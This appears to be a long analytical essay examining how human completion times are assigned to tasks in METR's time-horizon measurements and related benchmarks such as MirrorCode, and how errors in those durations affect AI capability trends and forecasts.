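METR does not name the five timed long tasks, but they are probably from RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems. The 2025 analysis used six RE-Bench tasks, all rated at exactly eight hours. Kwa and colleagues must have counted them as timed, since all 21 of their estimated tasks were in HCAST. The 2025 suite had only six timed long tasks in total, which leaves none for HCAST. Time Horizon 1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks and five timed long tasks. METR's public data could confirm that these are the same tasks. If they are, METR has no HCAST task with a measured duration of eight hours or more.

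The eight hours in RE-Bench are a time limit set by METR, so they are not a measured duration either. In one task, a person writes code for a graphics processor to run a certain calculation as fast as possible. In another, the person uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. Such work has no natural end because a better result is always possible, so METR measured the score reached within the limit.

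The eight-hour rating is reasonable in that a typical person who spends eight hours on the task will score near the threshold for success. Kwa and colleagues based that threshold on people who had worked for about eight hours. But the rating does not show when people first reached that score. Someone might pass the threshold after five hours and spend the other three on small improvements.

If METR had applied the HCAST rule to RE-Bench, it would have recorded when each baseliner first passed the threshold and left out everyone who never did. The durations would then almost certainly have been shorter than eight hours. How much shorter depends on whether scores were still rising late in the session. The eight-hour figure could also be too low. METR let RE-Bench baseliners use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than people would reach in eight hours of unaided work.

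These few tasks can greatly affect results. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model. When METR excluded tasks with public descriptions, including all of RE-Bench, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR attributed the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench after comparing the results with those of the previous model, Opus 4.5.

### How the other long tasks got their hours

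A researcher estimated the duration of each of the remaining 26 long tasks, possibly guided by QA runs and similar timed tasks. METR had at least one person complete each task in the 2025 suite to confirm that it was possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so METR did not count their attempts as baselines.

Comparison with similar timed tasks is probably a less reliable way to estimate the duration of long tasks than of short ones. If HCAST has no measured durations of eight hours or more, a researcher estimating a 20-hour task can compare it only with timed tasks of a few hours and must extrapolate.

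METR checked its estimates on tasks that researchers had given an estimated duration and baseliners had later completed. About 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true duration, a range of 4 to 64 hours for a task estimated at 16. The corresponding factor for a single successful baseline was about three. In METR's statistical model of these errors, the variance of an estimate (on a log scale) is about 1.8 times that of one baseline. One estimate therefore contains slightly more than half as much information as one successful baseline, and it costs much less.

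The check could include only tasks that some baseliner had completed. Estimates for the tasks that nobody completed could easily be worse.

METR also suspects that it has overestimated the durations of most of its longest tasks. The reason is statistical and would apply even if the researchers had no tendency to overestimate. When 6-hour tasks are more common than 12-hour tasks, more 6-hour tasks are mistakenly rated at 12 hours than 12-hour tasks at 6 hours, so the tasks rated as long include too many shorter ones. METR still sees good reasons to believe that several of its tasks really take at least eight hours.

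### A task rated at 18 hours, and its harder version at 10

For one HCAST task, METR required the contributor who wrote it to recruit and manage a playtester, a person who tries the task out. No baseliner ever completed the task, so METR's main evidence for its duration was the number of hours the playtester reported, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Both the playtester and the contributor earned more if that number was higher.

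The contributor was honest and trusts that the playtester was too, but finds the incentive worrying. Baseliners had the opposite incentive, because they got a bonus for finishing faster than others. If people responded to the money at all, timed tasks would look too short and estimated tasks too long.

METR's dataset listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Unless the easy version really does take longer, at least one of these figures must be badly wrong for the same reference person. The contributor does not suggest that it takes longer.

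METR's own figures imply errors of about this size. If the hard version really takes twice as long as the easy one, two estimates with independent errors and the scatter METR found would put the versions in the wrong order about a third of the time. But the errors should not be independent, since anyone who rates the two versions together can see which is harder. The reversed order suggests that nobody compared the two estimates, or that they came from different sources.

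This is one person's account of one task, and METR may have handled others differently. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the overall trend hardly changed. One explanation the contributor offers is that METR had corrected well for bias in its estimates.

Two of the METR paper's authors replied. One wrote that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are so expensive. He wished every task had baselines, but expected METR to move to a different way of arguing that models are safe before that happened. The other wrote that METR was most confident that some exponential trend existed on its tasks, less confident about the doubling time, and least confident about the exact time horizons. Neither responded to the points about the playtester's pay or the reversed durations.

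### How a 40-hour task can look like a 4-hour task

A successful baseline can also give a badly wrong duration. METR paid HCAST baseliners for at most eight hours on a task. Only successful attempts count towards the task's duration, so it leaves out people who would have needed 20 hours.

The contributor illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. The time people need for the first is spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours, and for the second between 1 and 100 hours. In both cases, the people who finish within eight hours have times spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours. Their geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm:

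exp( (8 ln 8 − 7) / 7 ) ≈ 4.0 hours

The same calculation with 10 or 100 as the upper limit gives the geometric mean for everyone.

| | Task taking 1–10 hours | Task taking 1–100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who finish within 8 hours | 78% | 7% |
| Geometric mean of their times | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Geometric mean if everyone could finish | 4.8 hours | 38.5 hours |
| Chance of at least one success in three attempts | 99% | 20% |

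METR's method would underestimate the first task by a sixth and the second by a factor of almost ten. With three attempts, the second task would usually have no successful attempt, so a researcher would have to estimate its duration. But one time in five, it would enter the suite as a timed task of about four hours. The failed attempts would distinguish it from a real four-hour task, but the recorded duration would not.

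Real tasks are unlikely to vary as much as the second one, but the failure rates on METR's longer tasks are high enough to matter. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models. They expected around eight hours, since they paid people for up to eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours.

Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because many baseliners gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. That is plausible, since quitting a two-hour task after 20 minutes doesn't show that the task takes longer than two hours. But some baseliners must also have failed because the task was harder than its rating, and the number who did can't be determined from the overall success rate.

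Kwa and colleagues therefore think that durations on their longer tasks may be underestimates, whereas METR, in a later analysis, suspects that the longest ones are overestimates. Both can be right, because dropping failed attempts lowers the durations of timed tasks, while selecting extreme values mostly affects the longest tasks, whose durations are nearly all guesses.

### What counting the failures would change

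To count failures as censored attempts, a statistician first assumes a general shape for the distribution of people's times, then looks for the version of it that makes the observed attempts most likely. The likelihood is

L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(cⱼ)

where f(tᵢ) is the probability density of finishing at the time tᵢ when person i succeeded, and S(cⱼ) is the probability that a person is still unfinished at the time cⱼ when person j stopped. The symbol ∏ means that all such terms are multiplied together. METR's current method uses only the first product.

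If one baseliner finished a task in 4 hours and three others were still working at the eight-hour limit, METR would list it as a four-hour task. If times are log-normal with the spread METR found among successful baselines, the censored analysis gives a median of about 12 hours. If the chance of finishing is instead the same in every hour of work, the estimated mean is 28 hours (total time worked divided by the number of successes) and the median is about 19 hours.

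Both 12 and 19 hours take better account of the three failures than 4 hours does. They differ only because of the assumed shape, and one success is far too little data to show which shape is right. More attempts would help, as would letting some people continue beyond eight hours.

METR (2026) decided against survival analysis because some failures had little to do with the task. This is a problem because the standard methods assume that the reason a person stops is unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. Someone who lacks the necessary expertise may never finish, and treating that attempt as censored would make the task look longer than it is for the intended reference person. Someone who quits because they are stuck would probably have needed more time than others who had worked equally long, so treating their attempt as censored would make the task look too short.

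The objection is weaker for people who worked seriously for the full eight hours. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio, so it could in principle separate those attempts from early exits and count only the full attempts as censored. Reviewing several hundred recordings would take time, but much less than collecting new baselines.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for the failures raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Since horizons are proportional to the durations behind them, this suggests that typical durations would rise by a similar amount, and the durations of tasks with many failures by more. ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the durations of those tasks refer to a more skilled person than the durations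 of the easy ones. The published data don't show whether METR did this.

### What it would cost to time a 40-hour task

One METR author told the contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, not counting technical infrastructure or bounties for new tasks. The 2025 paper reports 2,529 hours of baselines. If the two figures cover roughly the same work, an hour cost about $60. The very short tasks took almost none of this time, so the 286 successful baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench required an average of nearly nine hours of paid work each, or a little over $500 at that rate.

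A single attempt at a 40-hour task would cost about $2,400. If METR wanted three successes, half of the attempts failed, and failures took as long as successes, it would need six attempts, 240 hours and about $14,000 to time the task. If only a quarter of the attempts succeeded, the cost would double.

A limit of 40 hours per attempt would also repeat the problem with the eight-hour limit. If the median time is 40 hours, half of the people would need longer. If their times vary as much as those of METR's successful baseliners did, METR would have to be willing to pay for up to about 110 hours per attempt, or nearly three working weeks, to let nine out of ten people finish. The average attempt under that limit would take roughly 48 hours.

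By the same rough arithmetic, timing three successful attempts at each of the 26 long tasks that METR has not timed would take about 2,300 hours and cost about $140,000, if the tasks average 15 hours and half of the attempts succeed. That is close to what METR had spent on all its baselines at the time of the exchange.

Timing long tasks may also have become more expensive since then. METR's developer study of 2025 and 2026 found that many programmers no longer want to do certain tasks without AI, and a week of unaided work is a lot to ask of them. If METR let baseliners use AI, the durations would no longer be comparable with those of the shorter tasks.

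The need for longer tasks has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, and that leading models have nearly saturated even the larger suite.

### Timed work of more than a day elsewhere

Multi-day timings are scarce outside METR too. AISI has only a few baselines for the longest tasks in its main cybersecurity suite, none of which exceeds 12 hours. *FrontierFinance* includes two financial models that took analysts 35 hours each, longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, but these were not software tasks.

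## How are lengths assigned to tasks of weeks or months?

Claims about work that takes people weeks or months extrapolate well beyond the timed tasks, in two different ways. One is to estimate the length of a single task that nobody has timed. For example, *MirrorCode*, the web page of a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, estimates that rebuilding one program would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The other is to read a model's time horizon off the fitted curve at a point beyond the longest task in the suite. That horizon can be wrong even if every task in the suite has the right duration, because there are no results at that length to constrain the curve.

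The program in Epoch AI's example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Someone could estimate the hours such a job would take by adding up its parts, scaling from the amount of code, looking at the history of similar projects, or asking engineers or language models.

### Adding up the parts

Suppose an estimator splits gotree into 40 parts, one for each command, and judges that each would typically take six hours. The total is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks.

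This total is probably too low even if six hours is a fair typical time for every part, because some parts will take far longer than expected and no part can finish more than six hours early. METR found that about 80 percent of its own estimates were within a factor of four of the true duration. If the parts' times are log-normal and vary that much around six hours, the average part takes 10.8 hours and the whole job about 430. The estimator would get a realistic total by adding average times instead of typical ones.

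With 40 independent parts, random errors largely cancel, and the total would fall within about 25% of 430 hours roughly two times in three. But if the estimator misjudges every part by the same factor, for instance by imagining an engineer who already knows the file formats, the total is wrong by that factor too.

A list of parts also tends to leave out the work of fitting them together, and it can count shared work twice. Nearly every gotree command reads a tree from a file, but an engineer writes that routine only once. When Epoch AI asked language models to estimate the time behind code changes, it told them to think through the steps but not add up the hours, to avoid counting overlapping work twice.

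### Scaling from the amount of code

The best-known formula for turning code size into effort is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and had fitted to 63 past projects. Its simplest version, for small teams doing a familiar kind of work, is

E = 2.4 × S^1.05

D = 2.5 × E^0.38

Here S is the program's size in thousands of lines, E is the effort in person-months of 152 working hours, and D is the calendar time in months. For gotree, S is 16, so E is about 44 person-months, or 6,700 hours. D is about 10.5 months, which implies a team of four.

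| Estimate for gotree | Working hours | Lines of code per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end (2 weeks) | 80 | 1,600 |
| Epoch AI, high end (17 weeks) | 680 | 188 |
| COCOMO | 6,700 | 19 |

COCOMO's figure is ten times the high end of Epoch AI's range. This is partly because Boehm's projects date from the 1970s or earlier and his formula includes design, documentation and management, whereas someone rebuilding gotree has a finished program to imitate. But the low end of Epoch AI's range looks fast. The engineer would have to write 1,600 lines a day, or one every 18 seconds, for two weeks, unless the new version turned out much shorter than the original.

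The result also depends on the category the estimator picks. For software that has to meet tight constraints, Boehm used 3.6 and 1.20 in place of 2.4 and 1.05, which would raise the estimate for gotree to 100 person-months.

Even the line count can mislead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, lists 87,000 lines for qsv_select, another program in the benchmark, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. COCOMO would estimate 22 years of one person's work for it. The count presumably includes a lot of code that the task does not require. For Pkl, a programming language from Apple, Clark gives 61,000 lines, while the benchmark's main developer, Tom Adamczewski, gives roughly 100,000 in Epoch AI's interview *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

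Code size is an even weaker guide to task length when the code is written with AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, but he has to assume that each line of new code is as good and as concise as each line of old code. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same function, a formula fitted to human-written code will roughly double the estimated hours.

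In one small check, METR compared the number of lines of code one staff member committed each day with a language model's estimate of how long that day's work would have taken without AI. Line counts explained about 46 percent of the variation in the estimates. The model had access to the code changes, so this moderate agreement does not show that either measure tracks real working time.

### Reading a project's history

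A code repository records when people made each change, so an estimator can look up how many calendar weeks the original program took to write, but not how many hours of work. Ten weeks between the first and last change is at most 400 working hours at 40 hours a week, and the developers were probably doing other things as well.

LogicStar, a software company, cites a 2024 Microsoft Research survey in which 484 developers spent about 11 percent of their week coding new features, 9 percent debugging and 6 percent designing systems. If only those activities count, ten 40-hour weeks contain 104 hours of work. Other surveys that LogicStar cites put coding alone at 16 or 32 percent of the week, so the conversion from weeks to hours is uncertain by a factor of about two.

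When a team does the work, the estimator also has to decide which quantity to report. For gotree, COCOMO gives 44 person-months of effort over 10.5 calendar months. Neither is the time one person would need alone. A lone engineer would have nobody to coordinate with but would have to learn every part of the program. METR describes the time horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", so the time for one person is the closest match.

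A case from 2025 shows how calendar time and effort get mixed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Airbnb used language models to move 3,500 test files to a new framework in six weeks, and estimated that the work would have taken 1.5 engineering years by hand. The six weeks are calendar time, while the 1.5 years are effort, which thirteen engineers could supply in six weeks without any AI.

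The estimate also works out to about 51 minutes per file. METR requires that a long task not split easily into separate pieces, so by its rule most of this migration counts as 3,500 repetitions of a 51-minute task.

A project's history is also a poor guide to length when the new task is to copy the finished program. The original developers had to decide what the program should do, and they changed their minds along the way. Someone copying it can skip most of that, so the original development time is for a different and usually longer task.

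### Asking engineers or language models

An experienced engineer can also read the task and estimate how long it would take. For a two-hour task, the engineer has probably done similar work many times and knows how long it took. Few engineers have rebuilt a 16,000-line program alone from its documentation, so they have little to compare such a task with.

Language models can produce such estimates in bulk. Epoch AI used three models to estimate the hours needed for 7,524 merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, worked alone without AI, and spent no time in meetings or waiting for review. The models ranked the changes in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but their estimates in hours differed much more. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times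 the lowest.

With a disagreement of that size, one model would estimate ten weeks for a task that another put at four. Epoch AI took the middle estimate. When it gave the models more time to reason on 20 of the changes, the median estimate shifted by only 10 percent. But it had no true times to check the estimates against, and it warns that METR's comparison with human estimates does not transfer to Epoch AI's method.

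Epoch AI asked how long an engineer would need to produce exactly the code that was merged. Without AI, the engineers might have written less code or solved the problem differently, so Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. The same caution applies to any large piece of work by an AI system, because a person with the same goal might never have produced that much code.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate all its human completion times, and gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure for the same model. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is not purely due to errors in the estimated durations. Determining how much those errors contribute would require timing people on the WeirdML tasks.

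### MirrorCode's range of 2 to 17 weeks

In MirrorCode, an AI agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets documentation, example test inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run. Its version must give exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees while it works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of the programs, gotree, in 14 hours for $251.

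Epoch AI introduces its estimate of 2 to 17 weeks with "we believe" and reports no timed attempt by a person. Its web page for the benchmark gives the range without explaining the method. In the interview, before the full release, Adamczewski called the human times for the benchmark guesses and added, "We don't have data on this." He guessed "multiple weeks" for another task, a converter for the text format Markdown whose reference version also has about 16,000 lines, and called that guess "extremely speculative".

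The range of 2 to 17 weeks is also ambiguous. It could reflect uncertainty about how long one typical engineer would take, the difference between fast and slow engineers, or the spread of several people's guesses. In 40-hour weeks, it runs from 80 to 680 hours, a factor of 8.5. The geometric mean, about 233 hours or just under six weeks, could serve as a single estimate, but the true duration could be almost three times longer or shorter and still fall within the range.

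It is unclear whether gotree is two weeks of work or four months, but even the low estimate is 2.7 times the 30-hour rating of the longest task in METR's suite. Unless Epoch AI's lowest figure is far too high, Opus 4.7 completed a longer task than any METR had used to calculate time horizons in early 2026.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare command for date annotations. The benchmark requires 100 percent, so they did not solve the task, though Epoch AI reasonably considers them near-perfect. The strict rule also affects how long the task would take a person. Someone could have a working toolkit after five weeks and then spend days hunting for tiny differences in output, and an estimator who pictures a working toolkit would leave those days out.

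Critics can also question whether gotree is one long task. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, each simple to write, with little architecture connecting them. Epoch AI would answer that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Both points partly apply to gotree. Its commands need a common design, but once that exists, several engineers could probably write the rest in parallel. The work that has to happen in sequence may then be much shorter than the total.

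The models may also have seen gotree's source code in training, which no engineer in the comparison would have. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have helped. The possibility of memorisation doesn't change how long the task takes a person, but it makes success weaker evidence that a model could do other work of the same length.

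The caveats weaken as others repeat the result. Clark keeps the word "believe", but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that an engineer "would need" 2 to 17 weeks, according to the researchers. The hardest programs have the longest estimates, "weeks to months", and the accounts differ on how well models did on them. The Decoder reports that every model failed on all the large tasks, while Clark quotes the benchmark's paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl. The 19 days in The Decoder's title is how long an AI worked on one of the largest tasks, not an estimate of human time.

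### OpenAI's research tasks of "a few days"

AI companies also assign lengths to their own research tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines such an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

The word "including" makes the definition hard to interpret. A system that mostly did one-hour tasks and occasionally a three-day one would fit it, and so would a system that did only three-day tasks. OpenAI refers to its own measurements, but the definition doesn't specify the share of multi-day tasks, the success rate on them, which person or model judged their length, or whether OpenAI ever timed a researcher on comparable work.

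The reference person also differs from METR's. A skilled researcher at OpenAI presumably knows the company's code and past experiments, while METR's baseliners start without that kind of knowledge. The difference in completion time may be much smaller on work of several days than the 5 to 18 times that METR found on small repairs, but even at a factor of three, a task that takes an insider three days would take a newcomer nearly two weeks. OpenAI's "few days" therefore can't be placed on METR's scale without more information.

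Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. If the hours are estimates of human work, crediting the agent with all of them would be too generous, because a person still did part of the work, and if they are the hours the agent ran, they are not task durations.

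Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the figure at 3.1 and interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI delegates to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. To count output in days of human work, OpenAI would have to assign a human duration to every task, and any bias in those durations would also bias the 3.1 figure. Counting the agents' running time would avoid that problem but wouldn't measure how much human work their output represents.

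### Reading a horizon beyond the longest task

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and reported a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The upper end of the interval is almost twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so the suite has no tasks long enough to test that figure.

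People often discuss a horizon of one month, which METR counts as 167 working hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve). That is 5.6 times the length of METR's longest task. The fitted curve will still give a one-month horizon if a model does well enough, but little evidence would support that estimate.

If all 31 of METR's long tasks are treated as 15 hours long, then under the slope of 0.86 that fits its 2025 results, a model with a one-month horizon (167 hours) should succeed 89 percent of the time, and one with a two-month horizon (334 hours) 93 to 94 percent of the time. The expected number of successes is 27.5 for the first model and 29 for the second, so two broken tasks or two lucky runs could shift the estimated horizon between one month and two.

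The assumed slope matters as much. If a model succeeds on 89 percent of the 15-hour tasks, its horizon is 167 hours with a slope of 0.86, about 100 hours with a slope of 1.1, and about 290 hours with a slope of 0.7. Results on shorter tasks help to estimate the slope, but they can't show whether it stays the same beyond 30 hours. A model might keep succeeding at nearly the same rate on much longer tasks, or it might fail abruptly once a project becomes too large for it to keep track of.

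None of this is a serious problem for a four-hour horizon, because METR has tasks both shorter and longer than four hours. The model fails on many of the longer ones, and those failures constrain the fitted curve. To measure a one-month horizon equally well, METR would need tasks of one, two and three months, and some reason to trust their durations.

### Why a month of human work is a different kind of task

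In METR's self-contained tasks, a person or an agent gets the instructions, works alone and submits a result. Kwa points out in his METR post on limitations that most months-long work requires collaboration. When an engineer spends a month on a new feature, much of the difficulty is finding out what to build. The engineer asks colleagues how the old system behaves, shows users a first version and changes the plan when a manager's priorities shift.

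MirrorCode's tasks can reach several weeks without any of this because their specification is unusually complete. Whenever the agent is unsure what gotree should do, it can run gotree to find out. Very few month-long projects come with a finished copy of the product. Success on MirrorCode is therefore good evidence about long, precisely specified programming tasks, but much weaker evidence about the month-long jobs people usually have in mind.

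Collaboration also makes the human duration ambiguous. If an engineer spends a month (167 working hours) on a project and other people spend 20 hours giving advice, the task could count as 167 hours or 187. Testing an agent alone deprives it of advice the engineer had, but giving it that advice means it hasn't done all the work. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without feedback. He says "there is no right answer" because METR has no tasks in which an agent interacts with a human.

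## What do errors in the guesses do to trends and forecasts?

Forecasts about AI agents usually rest on a trend in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% time horizon of each leading model against its release date, with horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which was 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025. For any two models, it is

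D = (days between releases) / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The forecast time until models reach a longer horizon is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time, D. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon (167 working hours) was mid-2029.

Errors in task durations can change the trend line's level, its slope, or both, depending on whether the errors are random, the same factor for every task, or different for short and long tasks.

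### Random errors mostly cancel

To test the effect of random error, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's duration by a random factor drawn from the spread among real baselines. They repeated this 10,000 times and looked at how far the forecast date moved. Thomas Kwa writes in his METR post on limitations that the added noise had minimal impact.

Two things limit how much errors in task durations change the slope of the trend. Some durations are too long and others too short, so over 170 tasks the effects largely cancel. All models also attempt the same tasks. If METR lists a four-hour task at eight hours, every model's horizon rises somewhat, which raises the trend line more than it changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon for a similar reason.

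However, the random factors in this test were as likely to lengthen a task as to shorten it, so the test could not show what happens if the guesses share a bias.

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole analysis, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

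*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* removed the estimated tasks. The trend still pointed to month-long tasks before 2030, or by 2028 counting only models since GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Good estimates by METR could explain this, but the contributor also suggests that it could be because most of the estimated tasks were so hard that models never solved them.

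Under METR's formula, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, the value that fits METR's 2025 results, should succeed in 8 percent of its attempts at a 16-hour task. If the task really takes 8 hours, the predicted success rate is 14 percent, and if it takes 32 hours, 5 percent. Failing every attempt would be unsurprising at any of these durations, so the listed duration hardly affects the fit.

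A model with a 12-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 44 percent on 16-hour tasks and 59 percent on 8-hour tasks. Such a model solves many of the long tasks, and its horizon depends on how long METR estimates they take. The contributor warned that errors in those estimates might not stay negligible for the next year's agents.

### How random errors inflate the longest horizons

By early 2026, the best models had reached the range of task lengths where most durations are guesses. METR examined the consequences in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. METR suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than labelled, so a model that solves them would get credit for too many hours. Random error therefore tends to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models.

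It has the opposite effect on 80% horizons. If a task listed at 30 minutes really takes four hours, a model may fail it even though the curve predicts near-certain success, and a few such failures lower the 80% horizon.

METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. In the simpler one, it replaced every duration above 8 hours with 8 hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent, and some remained above 8 hours. METR concludes that the long horizons are not produced by egregious overestimates of the longest tasks. But the cap does not correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task that METR lists at six hours.

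The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds even more noise to the durations, measures how the horizons respond, and extends that relationship backwards to the case without noise. METR fitted the curve

horizon with added noise = reported horizon × e^(kλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise relative to what the data already contain, and k measures how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for noiseless data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, or by 36 percent. Horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

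This correction is very uncertain. A drop of 36 percent implies that doubling the noise raises the horizon by 57 percent on average, but in METR's simulations the increase ranged from 0 to 150 percent. METR can't rule out any true reduction between 0 and 60 percent.

Corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged only from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes across four success curves. That is mildly reassuring, though all four corrections assume the same amount of noise. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, but it is least sure about the noise in task lengths.

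Random error in the guesses can distort the trend. If it raises the newest models' horizons but not the older models', growth looks faster than it is.

### A constant factor moves the date

Suppose every duration in the suite is half as long as it should be. Every horizon is then half as long too, but the ratio between any two models stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The models are really one doubling ahead of their published horizons, so they will reach a one-month horizon one doubling time earlier than forecast. In general, an error by a factor of k moves the date by

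D × log₂ k

The table applies this to several factors, with the roughly seven-month doubling time of the long-run trend and a faster one of four months.

| Source of the factor | Factor | Shift at 7 months per doubling | Shift at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean instead of geometric mean | 1.25 | 2 months | 1 month |
| All durations wrong by a factor of two | 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
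| Error as large as the spread between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Contractors' times instead of maintainers' | 5 to 18 | 16 to 29 months | 9 to 17 months |

Kwa and colleagues compare an error in the horizon with an error in the growth rate. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of one month. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's horizon were half as long, they would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would need another 4.8 years.

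The difference between the two effects shrinks as models approach the one-month threshold. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, is only 3.8 doublings short of one month, so doubling the doubling time delays the forecast 3.8 times as much as halving the horizon does. For o1, it delays the forecast eight times as much.

The last row of the table also assumes that contractors are slower than maintainers by the same factor on every task. If that factor shrinks on longer work, switching to maintainers' times would also change the growth rate.

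### Errors that vary with length change the growth rate

Suppose the estimated durations follow this line:

log(estimate) = a + b × log(reference time)

The reference time is how long the reference person would really take. If b is 1, all estimates are wrong by the same factor, which a determines. The estimates exaggerate the differences between short and long tasks if b is above 1 and understate them if b is below 1.

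A time horizon is itself a task duration, so the same line converts a model's true horizon into the one that researchers would measure with these estimates. Writing the equation for a later and an earlier model and subtracting one from the other removes a:

log(later measured horizon / earlier measured horizon) = b × log(later true horizon / earlier true horizon)

The measured horizon therefore goes through b times as many doublings in the same number of days, which gives

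measured doubling time = true doubling time / b

For example, if the true horizon rises from one hour to four hours in a year, it doubles twice, or once every 183 days. With b = 2, the measured horizon grows sixteenfold and appears to double every 91 days.

Putting the estimates into METR's formula for the probability of success gives the same S-shaped curve, with its slope divided by b. The curve fits the models' results exactly as well as before, so readers could not detect the error from the fit.

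Real estimates also scatter around any such line, so b has to be calculated from the average real time for tasks with each label. METR's timings on SWE-bench Verified make this roughly possible.

### Why horizons doubled so quickly on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from six models' results on SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' time bins. The horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that annotators underestimated the easiest issues more than the others. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short, so growth would appear faster than it was.

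The seven baselines allow a rough check. The assigned durations of the two tested bins are 3.9 and 120 minutes, and the average measured times are 32.9 and 131.6 minutes. The assigned durations differ by a factor of 31, but the measured ones by a factor of only 4, so

b = log(120 / 3.9) / log(131.6 / 32.9) ≈ 2.5

If the true doubling time is 143 days, the measured one should be about 58 days. That is fairly close to the reported 70 days, so stretched labels could account for the whole difference in growth.

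They can't account for the horizons themselves, though. The same line converts o1's 39 minutes on METR's tasks into about 6 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, but Kwa and colleagues report 51. The table gives the same calculation for all six models. (The first four predictions are less reliable, because they extend the line well below the shorter of the two average times.)

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Predicted on SWE-bench Verified | Reported on SWE-bench Verified | Reported ÷ predicted |
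|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.07 min | 0.8 min | 12 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 0.14 min | 1.2 min | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 0.17 min | 6.0 min | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 min | 0.9 min | 5.9 min | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 min | 2.9 min | 16.9 min | 6 |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 6.0 min | 51.2 min | 8 or 9 |

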